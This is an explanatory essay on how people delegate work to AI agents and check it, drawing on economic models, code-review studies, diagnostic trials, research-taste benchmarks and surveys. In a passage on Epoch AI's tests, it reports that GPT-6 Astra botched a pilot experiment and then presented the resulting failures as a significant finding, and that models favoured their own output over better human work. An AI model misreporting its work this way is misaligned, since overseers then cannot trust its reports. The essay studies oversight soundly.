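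This also means a better AI system can make results worse. Suppose working by hand costs a poor checker 1.0. With an AI that is right 65 per cent of the time, this worker does the task by hand, which is worth 7.2 to the employer. If the AI improves to 70 per cent, the worker starts delegating without checking, and the employer gets only 6.2 because the AI is still less accurate than the worker.

Employers can pay workers for checking if they can observe it. A reward of 0.2 per unit of checking effort would raise the effort of a worker with a reliability of 0.3 from 0.49 to 0.75. After the reward is paid, the employer's result would rise from 6.25 to 6.56, still less than the 6.75 from working by hand. In the researchers' example, training people to check better usually improved results at a lower cost than training them to work faster.

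Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the thresholds visible, so the numbers are not predictions about real workplaces. The jump depends on the assumption that each delegated task is worth the same. When the researchers added a small cost that grows with the share of work delegated, the jump became a gradual change, but workers still delegated too much.

They also showed how to get the values from real data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched expert opinion on 17 of them (45 per cent) and the AI on 14 (37 per cent). With the AI's help, the clinician matched it on 15 (39 per cent), in about a third less time. By their formula, the clinician caught 9 per cent of the AI's errors, but that estimate rests on a difference of one X-ray.

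### The cost of automating and the cost of checking

If AI systems keep getting cheaper and people's time doesn't, the amount of unchecked work should grow. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this with two formulas. The cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. The cost of checking it is the expert's wage multiplied by the time a mistake takes to show, divided by the expert's experience.

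Doubling the computing power halves the cost of automating a task but doesn't change the cost of checking it. Experience makes checking quicker, but experienced people charge more. Someone with twice the experience and three times the wage costs 50% more to do the same check.

Some mistakes take much longer to show up than others. A programming error may appear within milliseconds, but a bad investment may not be apparent for years. The accountant found her script's mistake about payments in transit as soon as she tried March, but the double payment may go unnoticed until an auditor finds it or the supplier sends the money back.

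Catalini and colleagues use the term "measurability gap" for the difference between the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply and the share that people can afford to check. They expect the gap to widen. They also expect firms to use agents for work in the gap anyway, because each firm keeps the gains while others bear some of the risk. Huang's workers do something similar on a smaller scale.

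The argument depends heavily on what counts as checking. Catalini and colleagues classify any check that a machine can do, such as running a test, as execution. The remaining checks need a person by definition, so computing power doesn't make them cheaper. The formulas therefore don't determine how much checking will still need a person. If machines can take over most of it, the gap may stay small even though human time is as scarce as ever. The researchers expect that better tools for following what agents do will help experts see mistakes sooner.

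### Letting AI check AI

Many companies already rely on AI to check the work as well. The best evidence on this practice comes from a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can examine before it is added to the shared code.

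The company reached its target after ten months. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. Automated review handled much of the extra work.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
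| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |

Reviewers' comments suggest that they were still paying attention. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many changes as before without comment. An approval without comment doesn't show whether the reviewer read the change carefully. Changes written by AI also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same developers, and drew 9 per cent more human comments, which suggests that some reviewers still had to put effort into reviewing them.

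So far, quality doesn't seem to have dropped sharply. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to fix a bug soon after an AI-written change than to add a feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The measures also can't show whether the AI reviewers are catching what people used to catch. The accountant's script would look fine by these measures, because people don't undo changes or fix faults when they haven't noticed a problem. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects.

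Public software projects show a similar change in who does the reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61 per cent of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents had no review at all. But when agents' and people's pull requests in the same projects were compared, the agents' went unreviewed less often, at 29 per cent against 35 per cent. About 30 per cent of each had some human review.

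When people reviewed an agent's work, they usually did so alongside an AI reviewer. About a quarter of their comments were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 2 per cent in reviews of other people's work. Counting human comments therefore overstates how much people were judging the agents' code. The remaining comments also include remarks like "thanks", because the researchers couldn't reliably separate those from criticism.

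Catalini and colleagues object that an AI reviewer shares the blind spots of the AI whose work it reviews, so its approval creates false confidence. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80 of 100 faulty changes. A second, equally good reviewer with unrelated weaknesses would catch 16 of the remaining 20, but only 8 if half of those 20 are faults that neither model can detect. This is a good reason to use models from different companies, as some of Park's developers do, although models trained on much the same text may still share many weaknesses.

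People can share blind spots with machines too. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, the testers were even less likely to refuse those the automatic check had missed, though there were few such commands to compare.

AI review also changes how much checking is worth a person's time. Suppose a reviewing agent raises the chance that delegated work is right from 65 to 80 per cent in Huang's example. There are now fewer errors to find, so checking is worthwhile only for workers with a reliability above 0.31. The worker with a reliability of 0.3 stops checking, and the employer gains, because unchecked work is now worth 8.8 compared with 6.25 before. But suppose everyone believes the 80 per cent figure and the true figure is 70, because the reviewer misses the same things as the agent that did the work. The worker still stops checking, and the employer gets 6.2. Nobody is then checking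 closely enough to notice that the reviewing agent has added nothing.

Companies that build AI are already in this position with their own code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more, and another who says staff must have one model read another's output. Bodkin and colleagues also found that, in leading public AI projects, people wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grew.

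One proposal is to check whether people understand the work instead of asking them to read all of it. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research or a code change and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, as in an oral examination. As a group, they would need to understand its design and behaviour thoroughly, but they would not be expected to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. If they failed, work on it and any release that depended on it would stop until they had fixed the problem.

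No AI developer has yet published a commitment to such a system, and it would examine only a sample of the work. People can also understand a change thoroughly and still be wrong about whether it is good. But an examination can expose a decision that nobody knew they had made. If an auditor asked the accountant what her script does with the bank's file before it starts matching payments, she wouldn't be able to answer, and someone would have to find out.

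## Which decisions people should keep

The accountant might learn from an auditor's question that her script deletes identical rows. She would then have to choose whether to decide what happens to such rows herself from now on or leave that to the agent.

A person could have two reasons to keep a decision instead of leaving it to an agent. She may make the decision better, for example because she knows that firms sometimes pay a supplier twice. Or the decision may be hers to make, because she wants to make it or ought to, however well the agent would choose. People often give one of these reasons when they mean the other. A man who says that no computer could choose a care home for his mother may believe that choosing it is a son's job, in which case a better computer won't change his mind. Performance tests can show whether people improve a decision, but not who should make it.

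### When a reviewer helps

Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 per cent of cases correctly, a system 90 per cent, and the two together 80 per cent. The doctor does better with the system's help, but patients would get more correct diagnoses from the system alone.

A little algebra shows when a reviewer adds something. Suppose a system's answer is right with probability *p*. A person reviews every answer, corrects a share *g* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *f* of the right ones by changing them to something wrong. After the review, the share of right answers is *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*g*. This is higher than *p* only if (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pf*, which means:

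*g*/*f* > *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the system is right 80 per cent of the time, a reviewer raises overall accuracy only if they are more than 4 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If the system is right 95 per cent of the time, they must be more than 19 times as likely. The table uses invented rates to show how a reviewer who corrects 30 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of right ones would affect 10,000 answers from systems of different quality.

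| System is right | *g*/*f* must exceed | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,500 | 250 | 62.5% |
| 80% | 4 | 600 | 400 | 82.0% |
| 95% | 19 | 150 | 475 | 91.75% |
| 99% | 99 | 30 | 495 | 94.35% |

The reviewer is equally careful in every row. But a better system leaves fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil, so the same reviewer who greatly improves a poor system's results makes a good system's results worse. Huang's model of checking omits this danger because its workers never change a right answer.

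A reviewer who replaced every answer with their own would be as accurate as they are alone, so a reviewer less accurate than the system can help only by knowing when to keep its answers. The workshop owner does this by changing a late fee only when he knows something about the customer that the accounts don't show. He almost never replaces a correct fee with a wrong one, and he will still be useful if the agent becomes much better at its job.

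Reviewers can also check only the hard cases. Suppose the system that is right 95 per cent of the time gets 99 per cent of 9,000 easy cases right and 59 per cent of 1,000 hard ones. If the reviewer in the table checks only the hard cases, they correct 123 wrong answers and spoil about 30 right ones, which raises the overall result to 95.9 per cent. This works only if the system can tell which cases are hard and the reviewer is as good at those as at the rest.

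The formula also gives every mistake equal weight. If a missed fault is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer of a system that is right 95 per cent of the time needs a ratio of only 1.9, so the reviewer in the table, whose ratio is 6, is worth having. Missed faults are much worse than false alarms when screening for a dangerous disease or checking a command that could wipe a database.

A firm can check whether its reviewers help by following up the answers they changed and counting how many changes were for the better, without estimating any of these rates. In the 95 per cent row, that would be 150 of 625. The firm has to find out which answer was right, which is easy for an invoice but may take years for an investment.

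### People and AI together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and the middle of 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI. Compared with that stronger partner, the combination tended to do better when the person was the stronger one and worse when the AI was. It also tended to do worse on tasks that involved choosing between options and better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, though far fewer of the experiments tested creative tasks.

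Those systems are now old, and many were narrow programs built to sort images or predict a single outcome. The pattern matters more than the average because the formula predicts it. AI systems now outperform people at many more tasks, so human review should make results worse more often, unless people have become much better at choosing when to step in.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, yet access to the model barely improved physicians' scores.

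The gap between systems and doctors has grown since then. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

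These figures compare the system with physicians who worked without it, so they don't show what the two would achieve together. By the formula, a physician reviewing a system that is right 83 per cent of the time must be about five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one to improve the results. Generalists would also send many of the hardest cases to a specialist, who would presumably do better than 36 per cent. In a simulated case, someone has already turned the patient into a set of facts that the system can ask for. A doctor may notice what a real patient isn't saying, and that kind of knowledge lets a less accurate reviewer help.

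### Knowing what to work on

Even if AI systems give better answers, people may still be better at choosing the questions. Much of the recent evidence comes from AI research, where companies hand so much work to agents that they have begun to measure the results. Researchers there speak of "taste", which is close to judgement. *TastyBench*, a benchmark meant to measure taste in language models, divides it into strategic taste (choosing a problem and noticing when an oddity deserves attention) and tactical taste (designing and interpreting experiments).

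Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested tactical taste in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight problems typical of AI development, such as selecting training data, each with a score to improve. The person or model under test described experiments in words and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote all the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. At least two human experts attempted each problem without using AI to design their experiments, with a limit of 40 hours of computing on one chip. If an expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

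The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but the comparison favoured the experts because it used the best human attempt at each problem and all six of a model's runs. A run cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, while their final scores, regardless of computing used, have doubled only about every 15 months.

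The models were still weak at interpreting results. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was less able to distinguish real improvements from luck.

A model sorted 540 of the AI submissions by originality and found none with a component new to the literature. It found none among the human submissions either, 92 per cent of which tuned or combined known methods without altering them. The problems may have been too small for anyone to invent something.

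The result depends partly on models knowing how they are scored. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, so models had to work out for themselves what a good result would be. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts could see the score. But real research seldom has a clear score, and nobody has tested the strongest model without one.

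Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave models tasks from its own work, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models met 65 per cent of the standard on average. In November, a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 82 per cent, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models fully met the standard on any task.

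In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. In November, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious fault in a system that has to judge outcomes.

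Epoch's test also gets harder as models improve. The group removed a simple chart-drawing task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The remaining tasks are those models haven't mastered, so failing all of them is weaker evidence of what models can't do than it seems.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, estimated that agents finished, without help, 46 per cent of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours. TechRadar and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reported that success varied a good deal with the type of work.

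| Type of work | Tasks agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of models | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing software that serves models to users | 25% |

In OpenAI's figures, agents do best at analysis and worst at software, the opposite of what we would expect if they lacked only judgement. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at well-defined work such as coding than at open-ended tasks. These findings can both be right, because software that serves a model to millions of users has to fit a large existing system, while an analysis can stand alone.

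### Why the tests disagree

The tests differ in what people had decided before the model started. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn had chosen the problem and defined success, and a model could check its progress within minutes. In Epoch's tests, the model had to work out much of what a good result would look like. In OpenAI's, a researcher had chosen the task and judged it worth giving to an agent. OpenAI warns that changes in what its researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement since March, when the rate was 23 per cent. But if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, the rate will understate the progress.

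TasteVal compares a model with an expert working under the same limits, while Epoch compares its output with finished work that a colleague would accept. A model can choose experiments better than most researchers and still write a report that an editor would send back.

None of the three examines whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. This is hard to test because a problem's value may take years to become clear, so researchers use expert opinion as a substitute. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which the model must pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic looked for pairs on which people agreed, but estimates that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice only 77 per cent of the time. A model that matched the experts perfectly would have learned their opinions, which may be wrong.

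The other evidence comes from researchers' accounts of their own work. Infobae reports that OpenAI staff who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they considered central, and said models helped carry those ideas out. By GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people with all their ideas.

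These accounts probably overstate what people contributed, because the people giving them were judging their own work. The analysts in Anthropic's trial also seldom credited the AI with arguments they had taken from it. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

The claim that people know what to do and agents know how is therefore too broad. Where someone has already set the problem and the result is quick to check, the best models now choose the next step better than experts do. People are still better at recognising when work is good enough, at least by the standards of the organisations that tested this. Nobody knows who is better at choosing problems. The accountant has a different kind of advantage because she knows her firm, its suppliers and what last year's auditor complained about, and the agent will know these things only if someone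 writes them down. Her advantage may last longer than any general skill at choosing, though that doesn't settle how much employers will pay for it.

### Decisions with no better answer

The formula for reviewers assumes that each answer is right or wrong, but for some decisions the right answer depends only on what a person wants. A man with early prostate cancer may have to choose between surgery and radiotherapy, which offer similar chances of survival but different side effects. A system can give him more accurate odds than his doctor can, and it might guess from his messages which treatment he will pick. But even if the guess is correct, he hasn't made the choice yet, and he may want to change his mind after talking to his wife.

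Other decisions are worth keeping because people value the activity. A daughter would rather hear her father's own wedding speech, even if a language model would write a better one.

Another group of decisions puts other people at risk, and those people have a claim to a say whether or not they can forecast the risks better than a model. In a September report also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release its systems. It added that whether to let AI speed up its own development should depend on human control and "informed democratic choices". But OpenAI's own staff make these decisions, and most of the people who would live with the consequences don't work there.

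### What people say they want to keep

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 adults in the United States about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person rated how much of one task from each area they would want an AI system to do if it could do it completely, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task).

| Area | Average | Want it to do none | Want it to do everything |
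|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

The average for communication was close to that for travel. The averages for creative work, medicine and professional tasks fell between those for finance and mental health. People disagreed a good deal around these averages. In personal finance, about as many people wanted the system to do everything as wanted it to do nothing.

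Although the question told people to assume that the system was capable, their answers reflected more than what they wanted to do themselves. Trust in the system was strongly associated with wanting it to do more. After allowing for other factors, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with about half a point more automation. People who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted less automation, but this association was much weaker, at less than a tenth of a point for each point of worry. Concern about privacy made no separate difference.

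Many people may therefore want to keep a task because they doubt the system, as the man choosing a care home does if he means what he says. Their answers are likely to change as systems improve or become more familiar. People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more, although they may have tried it because they were keener from the start. The fulfilment effect is small in the survey, but a better system wouldn't remove it and might make it worse.

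People could also describe in their own words how they wanted the system to help. One was happy for it to work autonomously "but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy, in which people hand over the work but keep the authority. They usefully distinguish authority from how much work the system does and how closely the person stays involved. The patient with cancer, for example, does none of the medical work but has the final say.

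Their evidence that people commonly want this is weaker. Only 8.8 per cent of the responses explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override. Two thirds asked the system to help or work alongside them, which is little evidence of who they wanted to make the decisions. The researchers asked only people who wanted at least some automation, and a single researcher coded the answers. Some people may also have taken their authority for granted and not mentioned it.

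Drivers seem to want more explicit control. In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026) asked 126 people, mostly in Germany, how much a car should do by itself for 14 functions. At level 0 the driver does everything, at level 1 the car makes suggestions, at level 2 it acts once the driver approves, at level 3 it acts unless the driver objects, and at level 4 it simply acts. The average preferred level was between 1 and 2 for most functions, but 2.77 for weather updates, 2.48 for ambient lighting and 0.53 for starting a film.

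Danger doesn't explain this order, because overtaking another car scored 1.48, well above the film. The survey didn't describe any situation, so a film that starts by itself in a car may have seemed odd. Another possible explanation is that choosing a film is a matter of taste, while overtaking takes skill that people may expect a car to have. Zepf and colleagues also found that the features of a function, such as its risk or urgency, could help rank functions by how much autonomy suited them, but could not reliably predict what a particular driver wanted. A carmaker could use such rankings to choose defaults and let drivers change them.

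The largest workplace study is *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao and colleagues, 2025), in which Stanford researchers audited 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Wheeler and colleagues report that workers in the study most often wanted an equal partnership with an agent. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human control than AI experts thought technically necessary.

That gap has several possible explanations. Workers may know about parts of the job that the experts overlooked, in which case their control improves the result. They may enjoy those tasks, or fear for their jobs if they give them up. We can't tell from the size of the gap which reason applies. The experts were also judging the technology of 2025.

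### How far to trust the answers

Stated preferences are also a limited guide to what people would do. Wheeler's respondents rated imagined systems that never made a mistake or sent an awkward email. More than half of them used language models daily, so they were unusually comfortable with AI. In 29 per cent of the answers, respondents valued automating the task, as a one-time purchase, at nothing.

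People may also ask for control that they wouldn't use. Claude Code users approve almost every permission prompt, and most of Anthropic's testers approved even a clearly dangerous command. Adding more approval buttons in response to the survey would give people something they say they want but in practice click through. It might be more useful to find out what they want approval to do for them, because automatic screening can catch many mistakes but doesn't give anyone the final say.

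Respondents in the home survey also mostly answered as the person doing the task. Wheeler and colleagues found that people trusted a team of a human and an AI about as much as a human alone (3.43 and 3.41 on a five-point scale), and trusted an AI alone less (3.02). Vaccaro's results suggest that when the AI is better than the human at a task, the team often does worse than the AI alone. Patients who insist on involving a human may therefore be unknowingly asking for a less accurate diagnosis.

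### When keeping a decision makes it worse

Sometimes people want to keep a decision that an AI system would make better. Whether they should depends on who suffers the consequences. If a traveller enjoys planning holidays but books a worse flight than an agent would have, nobody else is harmed, and enjoyment is reason enough. The reviewer in the table who lowers a system's accuracy from 95 to 91.75 per cent adds 325 mistakes in every 10,000 answers. If those answers are readings of medical scans, patients suffer the consequences, and the reviewer's job satisfaction is a weak reason to keep the decision.

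The decision to have a human reviewer can be left to the people who bear the consequences. In Utah's prescription pilot, patients can ask for a human physician at any point. A patient who knows that the system is more accurate and still wants to talk to a doctor has made a reasonable choice about their own treatment. To make that choice knowingly, patients need accuracy figures for the system and the doctor, including the doctor's accuracy when working with the system.

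Leaving decisions to the people they affect is harder when one decision affects many people. A hospital can't let each patient choose how it allocates intensive care beds, and the patients would disagree. The case for human control then depends on whether people accept the body that sets the rules and whether that body can explain and change those rules. A more accurate AI system can help the body predict the effects of each rule, but it can't make the result acceptable to people who had no say in it.

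People can often divide a decision and keep both accuracy and control. The patient with cancer can let the system estimate the odds and still choose the treatment. The accountant can let the script compare thousands of rows, which it does better than she would, but she needs to decide whether to review identical payments herself, since she would have to explain a missing £840. She can tell the agent in one sentence to send her those payments, and when two of £840 turn up, she can ring the supplier and ask about them.

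## What expertise is worth when execution is cheap

The accountant needs five minutes to ring her supplier about two payments of £840, but it took her years of closing the books to learn that she should. Her salary used to cover both that knowledge and the hours she spent matching entries. An agent can do the matching for very little, so her employer is now paying mainly for what she knows. Her pay could rise because the valuable part of her job fills more of her day, or fall because the firm needs fewer days of her time.

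### Three abilities and a better tool

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, built a mathematical model of how a thinking tool, such as a computer or an AI system, changes the value of different abilities. The title comes from Steve Jobs, who compared the computer to a bicycle. The three economists separate these abilities:

- Implementation skill is how well someone turns effort into results, for example by drawing or calculating accurately.
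- Opportunity judgement is the ability to notice that something is worth starting or could be better.
- Payoff judgement is the ability to know what to do in a given situation, for example which treatment suits a diagnosis.

Judgement in the broad sense, telling which problems are worth working on and which outcomes are better, includes both opportunity judgement and payoff judgement.

Suppose a designer at the furniture workshop is improving a chair. In each round she notices a possible improvement with probability γ (the Greek letter gamma), which measures her opportunity judgement. If she notices one, she makes it and gains M, the value of the improvement minus the cost of her effort. Then she looks again, with the same chance as before. The first time she notices nothing, the work ends. If V is the value she can expect from the whole process, then:

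V = γ(M + V)

This holds because, with probability γ, she gains M and is back where she started, with V still to come. Subtracting γV from both sides gives V(1 − γ) = γM, so:

V = γM/(1 − γ)

A designer with a γ of 0.5 makes one improvement on average before she runs out of ideas, and a designer with a γ of 0.8 makes four. If each improvement is worth M = 1, their work is worth 1 and 4. A tool that doubles M to 2 raises those values to 2 and 8, so the designer who notices less gains 1 and the designer who notices more gains 4.

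The tool also raises the reward for learning to notice more. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half an improvement on average, worth 0.5 without the tool and 1 with it. In the fuller model, new ideas get harder to find as the work goes on, so these gains are smaller, but the tool still increases them. Implementation skill loses value because the tool supplies it. In the formula behind most of the economists' later results, a worker with half the skill gets twice the boost from the tool.

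### Why knowing what to do may not pay more

People work less hard when a tool helps them, and sometimes they ease off so much that the results get worse. Payoff judgement may therefore not gain in the same way, even though a better diagnosis is more useful to a doctor who knows how to treat the disease.

In an example with invented figures, one doctor always knows the right treatment for a diagnosis and another knows it half the time. A correct diagnosis is worth 10 if the doctor can treat it and nothing otherwise. For simplicity, both doctors put in the same effort.

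| | Correct diagnoses | Cost of effort | Value to the doctor who always knows the treatment | Value to the doctor who knows it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tool, and diagnoses improve | 80% | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Tool, and the doctors ease off too much | 50% | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |

When diagnoses improve, the doctor with better payoff judgement gains 4 from the tool and the other gains 3. When diagnoses get worse, the doctor with better judgement gains 1 and the other gains 1.5. Both doctors still gain in the second case because they save more effort than they lose in results, but their patients do not benefit. The workers in Huang's model who delegated without checking made the same kind of choice. In the formula Agrawal and colleagues use most, the tool's help and the drop in effort cancel exactly, so the value of payoff judgement doesn't change.

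### A gap that narrows and then widens

The model also offers an explanation for why computers widened the gap between high and low earners, while most early studies of AI found that it helped weaker workers more. An example with four designers shows how both could happen. Two have a lot of implementation skill and gain 4 from each improvement they make, while the other two have little and gain 1. In each pair, one designer makes an average of one improvement (a γ of 0.5) and the other makes 1.5 (a γ of 0.6). A modest tool raises the gain from each improvement to 5 for the skilled and 4 for the unskilled, and a strong tool raises it to 12 for everyone.

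| Designer | No tool | Modest tool | Strong tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, notices more | 6 | 7.5 | 18 |
| Skilled, notices less | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Unskilled, notices more | 1.5 | 6 | 18 |
| Unskilled, notices less | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 5 | 3.5 | 6 |

The gap shrinks at first because the tool makes up for poor implementation skill. Then it grows, because each improvement has become more valuable and some people notice more of them. In these figures, the ratio between the highest and the lowest keeps falling, from 6 to 1.9 to 1.5, so whether inequality rises depends on the measure. The gap shrinks at first only if people differ more in implementation skill than in opportunity judgement. If everyone is equally skilled at implementation, the tool widens the gap from the start.

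Agrawal and colleagues suggest that studies of AI so far may cover only the period when inequality is falling. Few of those studies measure judgement separately from skill. The closest is an experiment by Roldán-Monés (2024), who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric and refuting their opponents. This fits the model, but so would almost any early result, because the model allows inequality to fall and then rise. The model would be easier to test if anyone knew how widely opportunity judgement varies, because the point at which inequality starts to rise depends on that.

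### If the tool notices things too

All this assumes that the tool leaves γ unchanged, helping people make improvements but not find them. That was reasonable for drawing software, but agents with initiative already suggest tasks nobody asked for. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the best model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts once someone had set the goal. Agrawal and colleagues accept that generative AI supplies some of both kinds of judgement.

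How the value of human judgement changes then depends on what the tool detects. The table again uses the designers with γ values of 0.5 and 0.8, and a tool that doubles the value of each improvement.

| | Designer who notices less | Designer who notices more | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Tool notices nothing itself | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Tool catches half of what each designer would miss | 6 | 18 | 12 |
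| Tool notices exactly what the better designer would | 8 | 8 | 0 |

If the tool finds things that people overlook, good judgement about opportunities becomes more valuable, because each extra idea keeps the process going for longer. If it finds the same things as a good designer, her advantage disappears, and the employer may wonder why anyone should look for improvements. The accountant is probably in between, because an agent can suggest many standard checks on a set of accounts, but not the ones that depend on knowing her firm.

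Agrawal and colleagues doubt that full automation will take over easily. In their model, an automated system relies on judgement that someone fixed in advance, so it misses some opportunities that a person would spot at the time. A small drop in the chance of spotting an opportunity (γ) leads to a larger drop in the number of improvements. If a designer's γ is 0.8 and the system's is 90 per cent of that, or 0.72, the system makes about 2.6 improvements on average, compared with her four. They conclude that better tools make full automation less attractive, because the person using the tool gets more out of each opportunity.

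That conclusion holds only if the automated system stays the same while the person's tool improves. In practice the same AI models often power both, and an agent can change its approach when it finds something unexpected. The argument is stronger for a program with fixed rules than for the agents people use now.

### When the agent learns to object

The same economists, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, considered an earlier version of this problem in 2018, when most AI systems made predictions and people acted on them. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* showed that better predictions raise the value of some kinds of judgement and lower the value of others.

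The workshop owner's choice about late fees is an example. Suppose a polite reminder is worth 5 to him. A late fee is worth 8 if the customer can afford it and 0 if not. He has no idea which is true, so the fee is worth 4 on average and he sends the reminder. Only good news about the customer could change his mind. If he knows that a particular customer expects late fees and pays faster because of them, the fee might be worth 12 when she can afford it, or 6 on average, which is more than the reminder is worth.

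Now suppose an agent can predict exactly who can afford the fee. For those customers the fee is worth 8, so he charges it by default, and only bad news can change his decision. If the customer's husband has just died, for example, the fee might be worth only 4, and the agent does better with the reminder. As prediction improves, the valuable knowledge shifts from reasons to take a risk to reasons to avoid it.

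In 2018, the economists called this kind of judgement uniquely human, since nobody could write it down for a machine. But they saw that each time a person steps in, the machine gets an example to learn from. After enough examples, it can predict when the person would object, and its prediction replaces the person's judgement. They listed several obstacles: some events are too rare to learn from, privacy keeps some facts out of the data, and workers who expect the machine to replace them have a reason to sabotage its training. They also pointed out that a machine might copy the biases in human judgement.

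These obstacles look weaker now. The accountant can tell her agent in one sentence to send her any identical payments, instead of giving it hundreds of examples. A double payment may be rare in her firm, but a language model has probably read about many in other firms. Privacy still protects some of what people know. The owner heard about the death because he knows the family, and the customer may not want it recorded in a database.

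Once the accountant has written her rule into the agent's standing instructions, the firm keeps it if she leaves. Her bargaining power then comes from what she hasn't written down yet, or from noticing the next problem before anyone else does.

### Forty years of clerks

There is better evidence on how automation affected pay before agents existed. Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* starts from the fact that a job combines tasks of different difficulty, and a worker must be able to do all the tasks that aren't automated. If a machine takes over the simple tasks, the job demands more expertise, so fewer people can do it and they earn more. If it takes over the difficult ones, more people can do the job, so it pays less and employs more. MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor* gives the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of the streets lost its value when satellite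 navigation arrived. Many more people now drive taxis, for lower pay.

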